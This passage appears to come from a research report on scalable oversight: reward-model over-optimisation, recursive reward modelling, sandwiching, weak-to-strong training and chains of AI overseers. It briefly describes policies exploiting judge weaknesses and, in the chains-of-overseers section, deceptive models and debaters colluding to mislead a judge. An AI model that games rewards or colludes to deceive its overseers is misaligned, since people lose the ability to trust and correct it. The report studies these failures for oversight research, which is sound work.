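| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
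| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie wholly above zero, but the intervals only cover uncertainty about the recorded comparisons. Each setting had a single training run per type of judge, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs.

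Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains after peaking, falling by an average of 130 points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. The run in which the policy and reasoning judge both had 4 billion parameters clearly showed over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 under its own judge but fell from 803 to 501 under the gold evaluator.

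Longer training of the judge had a similar effect. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points as its static accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The version from step 250 trained a better policy than the final version, even though its accuracy was lower, at 79.2%.

A more accurate judge can be a worse source of rewards, and the experiments do not establish which of several possible explanations is right. Raychev and colleagues note that static accuracy is measured on human-written stories, while the judge has to compare stories from a policy that is still learning to write. Two judges that make the same number of mistakes can also lead a policy to learn different things, because some mistakes change the policy more than others. For reasoning judges, training rewards the final verdict whether or not the reasoning is sound, so the reasoning may fail on unfamiliar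 stories.

Increasing the size of the judge was more reliable. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the average of the five highest ratings rose from 1,467 with a 4-billion judge to 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. It can therefore be worth making a judge much larger than the policy it trains. Reasoning judges improved less steadily, and the 8-billion one slightly outperformed the 14-billion one. Across all the settings, a fitted curve gives a gain of about 136 points for each doubling of an answer-only judge and 116 for each doubling of a reasoning judge. The curve has six coefficients but was fitted to only 16 results, and the researchers did not test it on new runs, so its predictions are not yet as well supported as those of the best-of-n formula were in 2022.

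Policy size seemed to matter more here than it had for Gao and colleagues. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. This fits the idea that larger policies exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. However, the two findings aren't directly comparable, because Gao and colleagues' 2022 result concerned divergence at the peak rather than training steps, and a larger policy may diverge further with each step.

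The comparison of judge types has other weaknesses. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, so the training method rather than reasoning could explain the difference. All the trained judges worked on creative writing, and the results may not carry over to code or mathematics. The gold evaluator is an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the judges, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges that human readers would not.

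When the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with an answer-only judge began with the same line. The gold evaluator still rated these stories highly because it only compared stories written for the same prompt, so repetition across prompts did not lower their ratings.

A follow-up with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was inconclusive. It compared stories from the best policies in two settings and preferred those from the answer-only policies in 42 of 80 cases, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%. Based on the Elo leads in the table, the answer-only policies should have won about 60. The new judge used different criteria, so some difference is expected, but a gap this large suggests that much of the advantage depends on the judge. Human readers have not yet compared the stories.

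### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it among these uses. Even within the story-writing experiments, the better way to split 12 billion parameters between policy and judge depended on the type of judge. With an answer-only judge, an 8-billion policy and a 4-billion judge reached 1,645 points, compared with 1,513 for a 4-billion policy and an 8-billion judge. With a reasoning judge, the smaller policy and larger judge did better, at 1,488 to 1,402. A reasoning judge also uses more compute than an answer-only judge of the same size, because it writes much more text.

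Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, measured the division in terms of compute. Their study, from July 2026, splits the cost of reinforcement learning into three parts:

total compute = generating attempts + updating the policy + scoring the attempts

One study trained policies of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems while holding total compute roughly constant. A larger policy uses more compute per token, so the same total allows fewer attempts and updates. Scoring takes almost no compute with a simple rule, such as checking the final answer, but it takes a noticeable share of the total when a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores every attempt.

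The 3-billion-parameter policy performed best with about 72% of compute going to updates when the reward was a rule, and about 44% when it was the process reward model. Wilhelm and Kao warn against concluding that a learned reward requires less policy training. The share falls partly because the total also includes the compute used to run the reward model. Leaving that out would understate the compute used by the run.

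These shares also apply only when the training reward is the measure of success. On two standard sets of maths problems, the most update-heavy setting gave the best or joint-best accuracy for every type of reward, including the process reward model. When a separate model graded the quality of the reasoning, a middle setting scored highest. Of the five rewards, the process reward model led to the highest accuracy, at 71.4%, and the lowest was 69.8%. That is a difference of eight problems out of 500, too small to show that the extra compute for scoring was worthwhile.

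Wilhelm and Kao tried using small pilot runs to choose how to divide compute in later runs. The pilots correctly identified whether more or fewer updates worked better in a given setting, but using them to choose the division did not improve the reward in new runs. The study used one family of models, few repetitions and a training method that adjusts only a small part of each policy, so its percentages are a poor basis for planning other projects.

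## Tasks beyond human judgement

Difficulty scaling concerns tasks that people cannot reliably judge without help. The reason they cannot judge a task affects where a correct reward could come from.

Some work is hard to do but easy to check. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With known methods, the search time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip by following it. People can judge this kind of work even if no person could have done it.

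People could judge other work if they had far more time than anyone can pay for. An engineer might need a week to confirm that a change to a payment system is safe, which is reasonable for one change but impractical for ten thousand.

There may also be work that people could not judge however long they studied it. For example, a policy model might recommend a law whose main effects will take fifty years to appear and depend on mechanisms no economist understands. Reviewers could not reach a reliable verdict by studying the law further, and a developer who needs a reward this month cannot wait for the outcome.

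Some parts of a task can be harder to judge than others. A program can check in seconds whether new code passes its tests, while an expert might need days to rule out a hidden vulnerability. Perhaps nobody can tell whether the code's design will suit the company's needs in ten years.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

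Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. These results were hard to obtain but are fairly easy to check. A mathematician has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the original problem, and the computer can then check a proof that the mathematician may not be able to follow. A developer could use the result of this check as a verifiable reward.

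But the verdict applies only to the Lean code. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the problem may be solved even though nobody has verified the written argument. Rewarding a policy only for Lean code that passes would not train it to make the paper match the code.

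Results without a Lean version need expert readers, and major results typically take months or years to review, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each of the 372 problems has one main result, about 216 of those results lack a Lean version. At an assumed 500 hours each, reviewing them would take 108,000 hours, or about sixty years of one expert's working time. Producing the results took far less time, an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

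A developer's confidence in a proof is a poor substitute for expert review. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is "hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

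A developer could try training a reward model on proofs that Lean has checked and using it to score proofs that haven't been formalised. But the proofs that are easiest to formalise may differ from the others, perhaps because they use concepts that Lean users have already defined. The reward model could then be unreliable on the unformalised proofs, where it is needed, even if it is accurate on the checked ones.

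The manuscripts that may seem impossible to judge are better examples of work that is too expensive to judge. In an article reprinted as Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it incomprehensible. But a proof has to contain all its evidence, so with enough time, experts could rewrite it, fill in the missing steps or translate it into Lean.

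Better tools can make such work easier to check. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its Navier-Stokes solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. A recommendation about a law has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because its correctness depends on future events as well as on the steps of an argument.

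### How much oversight an hour buys

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that people who discuss scalable oversight pay too much attention to work that nobody could ever understand. He considers the central case to be an AI system that takes many actions, each of which people could assess given enough time, but the developer can't spend that long on every action. Better oversight then means more accurate assessments for the same amount of human time, or equally accurate assessments in less time.

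To train a reward model, people only need to be able to tell how good an action is. They don't have to know what the best action would have been.

Shlegeris argues that a project that has to oversee many actions will probably spend only a tiny part of its budget on each one. He also expects much of the risk from advanced AI to come from early systems that are not much smarter than people. If a project spent its entire budget examining one dangerous action by such a system, it would probably notice the danger, but reviewers could easily miss it in the few minutes they normally have.

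If this is right, difficulty scaling is partly a matter of labelling cost. Suppose the imaginary software company has 10,000 reviewer hours for 100,000 code changes, or six minutes per change. If a sound verdict takes three hours, reviewing everything properly would take 300,000 hours. The company has time for sound verdicts on about 3,333 changes, and a reward model must generalise from those to the remaining 96,667.

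Whether this is better than spending six minutes on each change depends on the reward model's accuracy. If six-minute verdicts are right 80% of the time, reviewing every change that way would produce 20,000 wrong verdicts. If three-hour verdicts are always right, combining them with the reward model produces fewer errors as long as the model is right on more than about 79% of the changes it scores. By keeping 333 of the three-hour verdicts for testing, the company could measure an accuracy of around 85% to within about four percentage points.

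The company could also train a reward model on the quick verdicts, since it gets 30 of them for the price of one careful verdict. If reviewers' mistakes were random, the extra verdicts would make up for any error rate below about 41%, by the earlier formula, so quick verdicts would usually be the better purchase.

When reviewers make the same mistakes, adding more quick labels doesn't average those mistakes out, so careful labels become much more valuable. Shlegeris suggests that developers of advanced systems may do best with far fewer and much more expensive labels than they use today, particularly if larger models learn more from each label.

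Rare problems are difficult under either approach. If one change in 1,000 contains a well-hidden vulnerability, a random sample of 3,333 will include about three of them. The reward model would have to learn from those three to recognise the other 97 or so. The company would need a way to choose suspicious changes for the three-hour review, and might have to plant some vulnerabilities of its own to get enough examples.

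### Where a larger budget stops helping

Shlegeris distinguishes between having too few verdicts and getting them too late. An agent that has to wait three hours for approval may be much less useful, and training on a policy's latest outputs works less well when labels are delayed. Hiring more reviewers increases the number of verdicts but doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for each one, and it can't help if the evidence won't exist for fifty years.

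A larger labelling budget also doesn't help when people couldn't judge an action soundly even with unlimited time. Shlegeris accepts that such actions are possible, and his argument is about which cases will matter most in practice. It depends on the most important systems being close enough to human ability for intensive investigation to work. The further a system exceeds human ability, the less the argument applies.

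The company could still train a reward model on changes that its engineers can judge in three hours, then use it on changes that they can't judge. The model might be right about those changes, but a high test score wouldn't show whether it was, because all 333 test verdicts come from changes that engineers can judge.

### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 for tasks that people cannot evaluate alone, has these steps:

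1. People judge an agent's work on a task they can evaluate unaided. Developers train a reward model on those judgements, then train the agent against its scores.
2. That agent helps people evaluate a second agent's work on a harder task. It might summarise long documents, find relevant facts or solve smaller problems that people give it.
3. People use this help to compare the second agent's outputs. Their judgements train a new reward model, which supplies the reward for the second agent.
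4. The second agent then helps people evaluate a third agent on a still harder task, and so on.

Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes fantasy novels. Training it directly would require people to read whole novels and judge their quality. Instead, an assistant could summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they could also judge whether the assistant did them well. They would then use its reports to judge the novels.

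The method assumes, as ordinary reward modelling does, that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, helping someone evaluate a novel should be easier than writing one, and the assistant can be less capable than the novelist. Leike and colleagues support the assumption by citing the widespread belief among computer scientists that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. They acknowledge exceptions, such as a "yes" or "no" answer, which takes no effort to write but may have to be worked out from scratch to be checked. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which a person can usually evaluate more easily than produce.

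The assistant's reports also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them assesses whether the plot makes sense, the novelist agent could learn to write elegant prose with an incoherent plot and still score well. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions. The second agent could catch omissions it recognises, but people would still need some way to tell when the evaluation covered everything.

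Judging a novel is slow but possible, since a reader could do it in a few days. Developers could therefore test the method by having some people read the novels in full. Leike and colleagues also want to apply the method to tasks such as introducing a gene into an ecosystem. An assistant can help there only if people can break the evaluation into parts they understand, and it is much less obvious that they could.

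Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. If an assistant overlooks contradictions in plots, people who rely on its reports will reward contradictory novels, and the agent trained on those rewards may be worse at spotting contradictions when it is used as an assistant. If each of five stages independently made 5% of sound verdicts wrong, and nothing corrected the errors, about 77% would still be sound after the fifth stage (0.95 to the fifth power). The withdrawn mathematics manuscripts are a small example of a single error invalidating work built on it.

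Errors could also shrink if later stages catch earlier mistakes. In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested using several agents at once, or training agents to look for each other's errors. If developers could show that errors stay within a limit at every stage, they could argue by induction that the whole series is safe, with the safety of each stage following from that of the one before. Leike and colleagues explained what such an argument would need but didn't show that errors stay within a limit.

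### Sandwiching

Researchers who want to know whether people can supervise a more capable model need a way to tell when the people are right. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching, which uses tasks on which a model's abilities lie between those of ordinary participants and those of experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and experts check the results at the end.

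Medical advice is one of Cotra's examples. A language model may have read more medical research than any doctor, but it has also read outdated studies and a lot of bad advice. A group without medical training would try to get only sound advice from it, without consulting doctors or medical books. Doctors would then check how well the group had done. With a superhuman model, everyone may be in the group's position, with no experts to check the results.

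In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people could question a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant however they liked. One task used specialised exam questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark, and the other used questions about long stories that participants didn't have enough time to read. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts to check the answers.

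| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four assisted people, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone. On questions about a story, they asked the assistant for quotations and checked them against the text. On exam questions, they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer.

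However, the four participants also became overconfident when they worked together. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. A reward model trained on these answers as if they were certain would learn from quite a few errors.

The experiment had results from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded one participant from each task for doing better alone than the assistant, because the experiment needed people who did worse. They also told participants the correct answer after each question so that people could learn which strategies worked, which would be impossible on a task where nobody knows the answer. The feedback probably made little difference to the scores, as accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But it meant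 that participants never had to decide for themselves whether their strategy was reliable.

### When assisted judges defer to the model

A later reanalysis made the exam results less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that Bowman and colleagues' participants were significantly less likely to answer a question correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. Participants may have talked for longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the assistant said.

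This strategy can beat both the person and the assistant even if nobody evaluates any answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the assistant gets 60% right on every kind of question. The person alone would score 47.5%. Using the strategy, they would score 30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%, or 72%. The gain over the assistant comes entirely from knowledge the assistant lacks, so it would disappear with an assistant that knew everything the person did, which is when oversight would be needed most.

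Recchia and colleagues therefore designed a test on subjects that participants would know very little about. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the chat model was usually but not always right. For each person, exactly three of the model's four initial answers were correct, so anyone who accepted them all would have scored 75%.

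Participants scored about 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, which was still significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong. But to average 71%, they must also have rejected roughly 100 of the model's 576 correct answers.

Not all of the 72 successes were due to good judgement. In 20 of those conversations, the model had changed its answer and argued for the correct one. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer by questioning it in different ways. These 40 are the study's best evidence that people can supervise a model on subjects they know little about, and they make up about a fifth of the cases that needed supervision.

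Half of the participants first saw the model's arguments for both answers. This was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. These participants were less inclined to move towards the model's initial answer, and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but seeing both arguments gave no significant advantage overall. Offering a bonus for good questioning strategies did not help either.

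In a second study, participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This is a problem for methods that give judges more time and better tools, because the extra effort can make a mistaken label look more trustworthy.

Recchia and colleagues suggest comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the model's answers. This comparison is especially important for reward models, because if assisted judges are right 71% of the time and the model 75%, using the judges' labels could make the reward worse. The labels might still be useful if developers could identify questions that people were likely to get right and the model wrong.

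### Weak supervisors and stronger students

Another approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, is to train a capable model on labels that will contain mistakes, in the hope that it learns the right thing anyway. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of human supervisors. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They then checked whether the larger model was more accurate than the small one.

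They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap, which is a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

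A student can do better than its supervisor because it may already have learned the relevant concept in earlier training. The labels then only have to indicate which concept to use, and a few wrong ones may not matter much. The larger reward model in the company example, which marked down a simultaneous-write bug despite reviewers' labels, would be an example of this. But a capable student could also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes, especially if they follow a pattern.

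Burns and colleagues used a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 to train GPT-4, a far more capable model. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5, but only when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident predictions where the labels disagreed. Results were much weaker for reward models, where a larger model trained on a smaller model's preference labels typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap. Lee and colleagues got useful labels from a model no larger than the policy, but that is a different case because the labeller was not weaker than the policy.

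The gold evaluator experiments measured how well a reward model could copy a judge that was assumed to be right. On tasks beyond human judgement, the judge is often wrong, and the reward model is supposed to be more accurate than the judge.

Small models may also be a poor stand-in for people. Burns and colleagues warned that future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than their student models imitated a small model's mistakes, because future models will have read so much human writing. Calculating the ceiling also requires correct labels, so developers can only measure PGR on tasks with known answers and hope for a similar result on work that nobody can judge.

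### Chains of overseers

Engels modelled chains of AI overseers. The overseer plays a game against a stronger system, and if the overseer wins, the stronger system becomes the overseer in the next game. This resembles recursive reward modelling with the people removed after the first step. Engels's estimates come from four games, of which Debate is closest to evaluating answers.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and decides who is right, without access to the correct answer or any source text the debaters may be using. Debate is meant to help a weaker judge because each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors.

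Engels rated every model for general capability, based on public votes between chatbots' answers, and separately for skill as a judge and as a debater. As in the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two sides' ratings in the game determines the overseer's chance of winning. That chance is about 9% if the opponent is 400 points ahead. A gap in general capability may produce a larger or smaller gap in the game ratings, depending on how much capability helps each side.

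On questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. Debaters probably gained little because their opponents improved too. This is promising because it suggests a judge could improve faster than the systems trying to mislead it. But on one of the other three sets of questions, judges' skill also stayed mostly flat.

A chain works only if the overseer wins every game, so Engels multiplied each step's probability of success and looked for the number of steps that gave the highest overall probability. Smaller steps make each game easier to win but add more chances to fail. For example, if three steps each have an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only about 51% of the time.

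The 51.7% at the top of the range given earlier, for a gap of 400 points in general capability, comes from Debate. The other three games came out between 9.4% and 13.5%. Debate's figure is only slightly better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random in a single debate would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so the comparison makes Debate look better than it is.

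Nobody ran these chains. Engels measured single games, fitted lines to the results, and assumed that the lines continued and that each step was independent of the others. A real chain might do better if later overseers caught earlier mistakes, but it could also do worse, because an overseer that wrongly approves a deceptive model hands the next decision to that model. The debaters in the experiment were also following instructions to oppose each other. More advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge, and then their debate would no longer help it find the truth.

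## Which sense each method serves, and whether one brings another

Each method below has a main sense of "scalable" that it targets, though it may fall short even there.

| Method | Sense it targets | What it spends | Missing evidence in the other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models trained on human labels | Label cost | Labellers' time | Compute: predictable gains in policies as people judge them. Difficulty: correct rewards where labellers share a mistake |
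| AI feedback | Label cost | Compute for each label, and people's time on instructions and checks | Compute: a curve that forecasts the gain from a larger labeller. Difficulty: correct labels on work people cannot check |
| Label-free training | Label cost | Compute, plus existing text or unlabelled problems | Compute: steady gains from longer training on a model's own confidence. Difficulty: correct rewards where the model is usually wrong |
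| Larger reward models | Compute | Compute and memory | Label cost: a reliable saving in human labels. Difficulty: reliable correction of labellers' shared mistakes |
| More computation per judgement | Compute | Compute for every output scored | Label cost: less human labelling for the same quality. Difficulty: correct verdicts where the model is usually wrong |
| Verifiable rewards | Label cost, and difficulty where the checker covers the whole task | People's time on problems, answers and tests | Compute: better verdicts from a fixed checker. Difficulty: anything the checker leaves out |
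| Recursive reward modelling | Difficulty | People's time at every stage, and compute for every assistant | Label cost: assisted labels cheap enough for training. Compute: a predictable gain from larger assistants |
| Weak-to-strong training | Difficulty | A weak supervisor's labels, and compute for the student | Label cost: a measured saving with human supervisors. Compute: a predictable curve for reward models |

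Verifiable rewards appear under two senses because what a checker can grade depends on the task. Lean can confirm a proof that no mathematician can follow, but a rule that compares final answers grades even some ordinary mathematics badly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained policies on two sets of problems, one with answers that such a rule grades easily and one with answers it grades badly. With the rule as the reward, policies averaged 39.6 after training on the first set and 35.7 after training on the second, because the rule made more mistakes on the second. With a language model as the verifier, they averaged 41.2 after training on the first set and 43.4 after training on the second. The problems had reference answers, though, so even those the rule graded badly were not beyond human judgement.

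Checkers can also take a lot of human work to write. For an agent that operates a computer, somebody has to write a script that checks whether each task succeeded. *RLAnything* (2026) trained such an agent using only a reward model's scores for each step, and that agent did better than one trained on the scripts' results.

Some researchers would classify AI feedback under difficulty scaling. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists it with debate and weak-to-strong generalisation as a way of supervising systems that surpass people. This report puts it under label cost because, in the direct comparison with human labels, Lee and colleagues asked people to rate the resulting policies, which only works on tasks that people can judge.

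The two methods that target difficulty differ along a line drawn in Hase's lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, between improving people's ability to evaluate and getting a model to generalise correctly. Recursive reward modelling tries to improve the evaluations by delegating parts of each judgement to learned evaluators (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). Weak-to-strong training accepts poor evaluations and relies on the stronger model to generalise correctly from them. The method in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) falls between the two. Weak models critique a stronger model's work instead of labelling it, since a supervisor may be able to spot a flaw in an answer it could not judge as a whole. The critiques improved the stronger model on reasoning and alignment benchmarks. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is still unclear whether any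 of these methods work on research tasks that lack a clear test of success.

### Label cost and compute

If a shortage of labels is all that limits a reward model, a method that needs fewer labels should also help it improve with compute. A developer who can generate comparisons automatically can keep training for as long as the hardware allows, which is how Dou and colleagues obtained their scaling curves. Rewards that need no labels can also withstand more optimisation. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths policy with a supervised process reward model, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, but it was more stable with their label-free model.

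But some label-free rewards get worse with more training. In one common method, the policy answers each problem several times and gets a reward for every answer that matches the most common one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested rewards that come entirely from the policy's own outputs or confidence. Performance rose and then fell with every method, though at different times. Rewarding the most common answer makes it more common, whether or not it is right. If 40% of a policy's answers to a problem are 12 and 30% are the correct answer, 15, training makes 12 more common.

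Adding unlabelled problems may not help either. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that collapse grew with the size of the training set, although it also describes conditions under which extra data stops causing collapse. Self-verification, where a model checks answers that are easier to check than to produce, kept improving in the study that found the rise and fall. A developer therefore can't infer from a low labelling cost whether more compute will help or hurt.

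Does more compute reduce the need for labels? It could do so if a larger model already knows most of what the labels would teach it. The WorldPM experiments by Wang and colleagues allow a rough test, because they fine-tuned models of two sizes on preference datasets of different sizes. These scores are for models without the earlier training on Stack Exchange votes:

| Test | 7 billion parameters, 7,000 pairs | 7 billion parameters, 800,000 pairs | 72 billion parameters, 7,000 pairs |
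|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 56.3 | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.0 | 79.0 | 69.9 |
| Coding (MBPP-Plus) | 72.2 | 75.1 | 70.5 |

On the knowledge questions, a model about ten times the size made up for having less than a hundredth of the labels, but the extra size didn't help on these maths and coding tests. The large model with 7,000 pairs beat the small one with 800,000 on three of the eight tests with known answers, though the two datasets came from different sources, so the number of labels is not the only difference. After training on the votes as well, the large model won on seven of the eight with the same 7,000 pairs. However, those votes are also human judgements, and there were far more of them than the labels they replaced.

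The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived on what labels can achieve applies to a reward model of any size. But they assume that the quality of each answer is independent of every other answer's, so labels on some answers give no information about the rest. A large model trained on a lot of text about software can infer quite a lot about code that nobody has labelled, so the theory doesn't rule out that a larger model could need fewer labels.

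Compute can also buy labels directly, by paying for machine judges. How many human labels this replaces depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula for correlated measurements gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

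n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. At the same correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones (the limit is 1/0.21, or about 4.8). Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples, which someone has to produce, to find the shared mistakes.

### Label cost and hard tasks

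Methods that reduce labelling cost can sometimes also make hard tasks easier to supervise. An expert who cannot identify the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist might not know what is wrong with a patient but be confident that it isn't heart disease. Researchers call this judgement a complementary label, and learning from such labels is one of several techniques that use weaker forms of supervision. *Partitioned Human Supervision* uses complementary labels from experts in different fields for tasks that no single expert could verify.

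A few labels can also help on problems without known answers. *TRUER* (2026) uses labelled problems to train a model that corrects majority-vote rewards on unlabelled ones. The training emphasises cases where the majority answer was wrong and a minority answer was right. The method outperformed plain majority voting and narrowed the gap to policies trained with the true answers.

Cheap labelling does not guarantee reliable judgement, because an AI labeller can have blind spots of its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined judges that mark another model's answer as correct when it matches their own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

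Suppose such a judge answers 70% of questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time can agree with it on at most 80% of questions, so the judge will underrate it. A model that is right only 50% of the time could also agree with it on 80%, if it makes all of the judge's mistakes. The judge would then rate this model at least as highly as the more accurate one. Another million labels from this judge would cost little but would not fix the problem.

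*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a trade-off between how scalable a reward is and how independent its evidence is. A model's confidence in its own answers takes almost no resources to collect, but it cannot reveal a mistake they all share. The survey suggests adding occasional outside checks, such as running code, using a fixed judge from another model family or asking experts to audit a sample. These checks have to stay out of the training reward, or the policy may learn to satisfy them too.

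A method that works on hard tasks would reduce labelling costs if people only had to label easy tasks and the reward model could handle the rest. Otherwise, help with a hard judgement tends to make each label more expensive. If a case has ten possible diagnoses, a doctor who recognises the right one needs to give only one label, while a doctor who reaches it by elimination needs to give nine. Recursive reward modelling adds costs in a similar way. In the fantasy novel example, people would have to judge the assistant's work before comparing any novels.

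### Training on easy problems, scoring hard ones

The best evidence that a reward model can learn from easy tasks and score hard ones comes from mathematics. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The researchers trained policies and reward models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, and gave the models only the questions from levels 4 and 5.

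The reward models scored individual steps, whole solutions or both. One use for them was weighted voting. The policy writes many solutions, each weighted by the product of its step scores, and the final answer with the largest total weight wins. If three solutions give 12 with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and one gives 15 with a weight of 0.7, a simple majority vote picks 12 but the weighted vote picks 15.

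Reward models trained on the easy levels improved on ordinary majority voting, especially on the hard problems. On a test covering all five levels, a 34-billion-parameter policy reached 52.5% when a reward model helped choose among 1,024 solutions. A policy of the same size, fine-tuned on the easy levels, reached at most 46.0% with majority voting over 256 solutions. Sun and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the easy levels could beat ordinary fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers, even when those methods used data from all five levels.

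This supports the idea that a judge can generalise further than the policy it trains. But leaving out the labels for levels 4 and 5, which contain about 55% of the problems, saves only a little over half the labelling work if each problem takes the same effort. The saving would grow if the reward model kept working as more hard problems were added. Competition problems are also well within human judgement, and level 5 problems may be much more like level 3 problems than unsolved problems are.

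Later evidence is less encouraging. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained strong reward models on labels from weaker ones. They tested each strong student on new examples from the same dataset and on other datasets about the same quality, such as harmlessness. In one case, the student beat its weak teacher by 1.48 percentage points on its own dataset but by only 0.52 on another. The datasets differed more in prompts, style and labelling rules than in difficulty, so the gains carried over unreliably even without a deliberate move to harder tasks.

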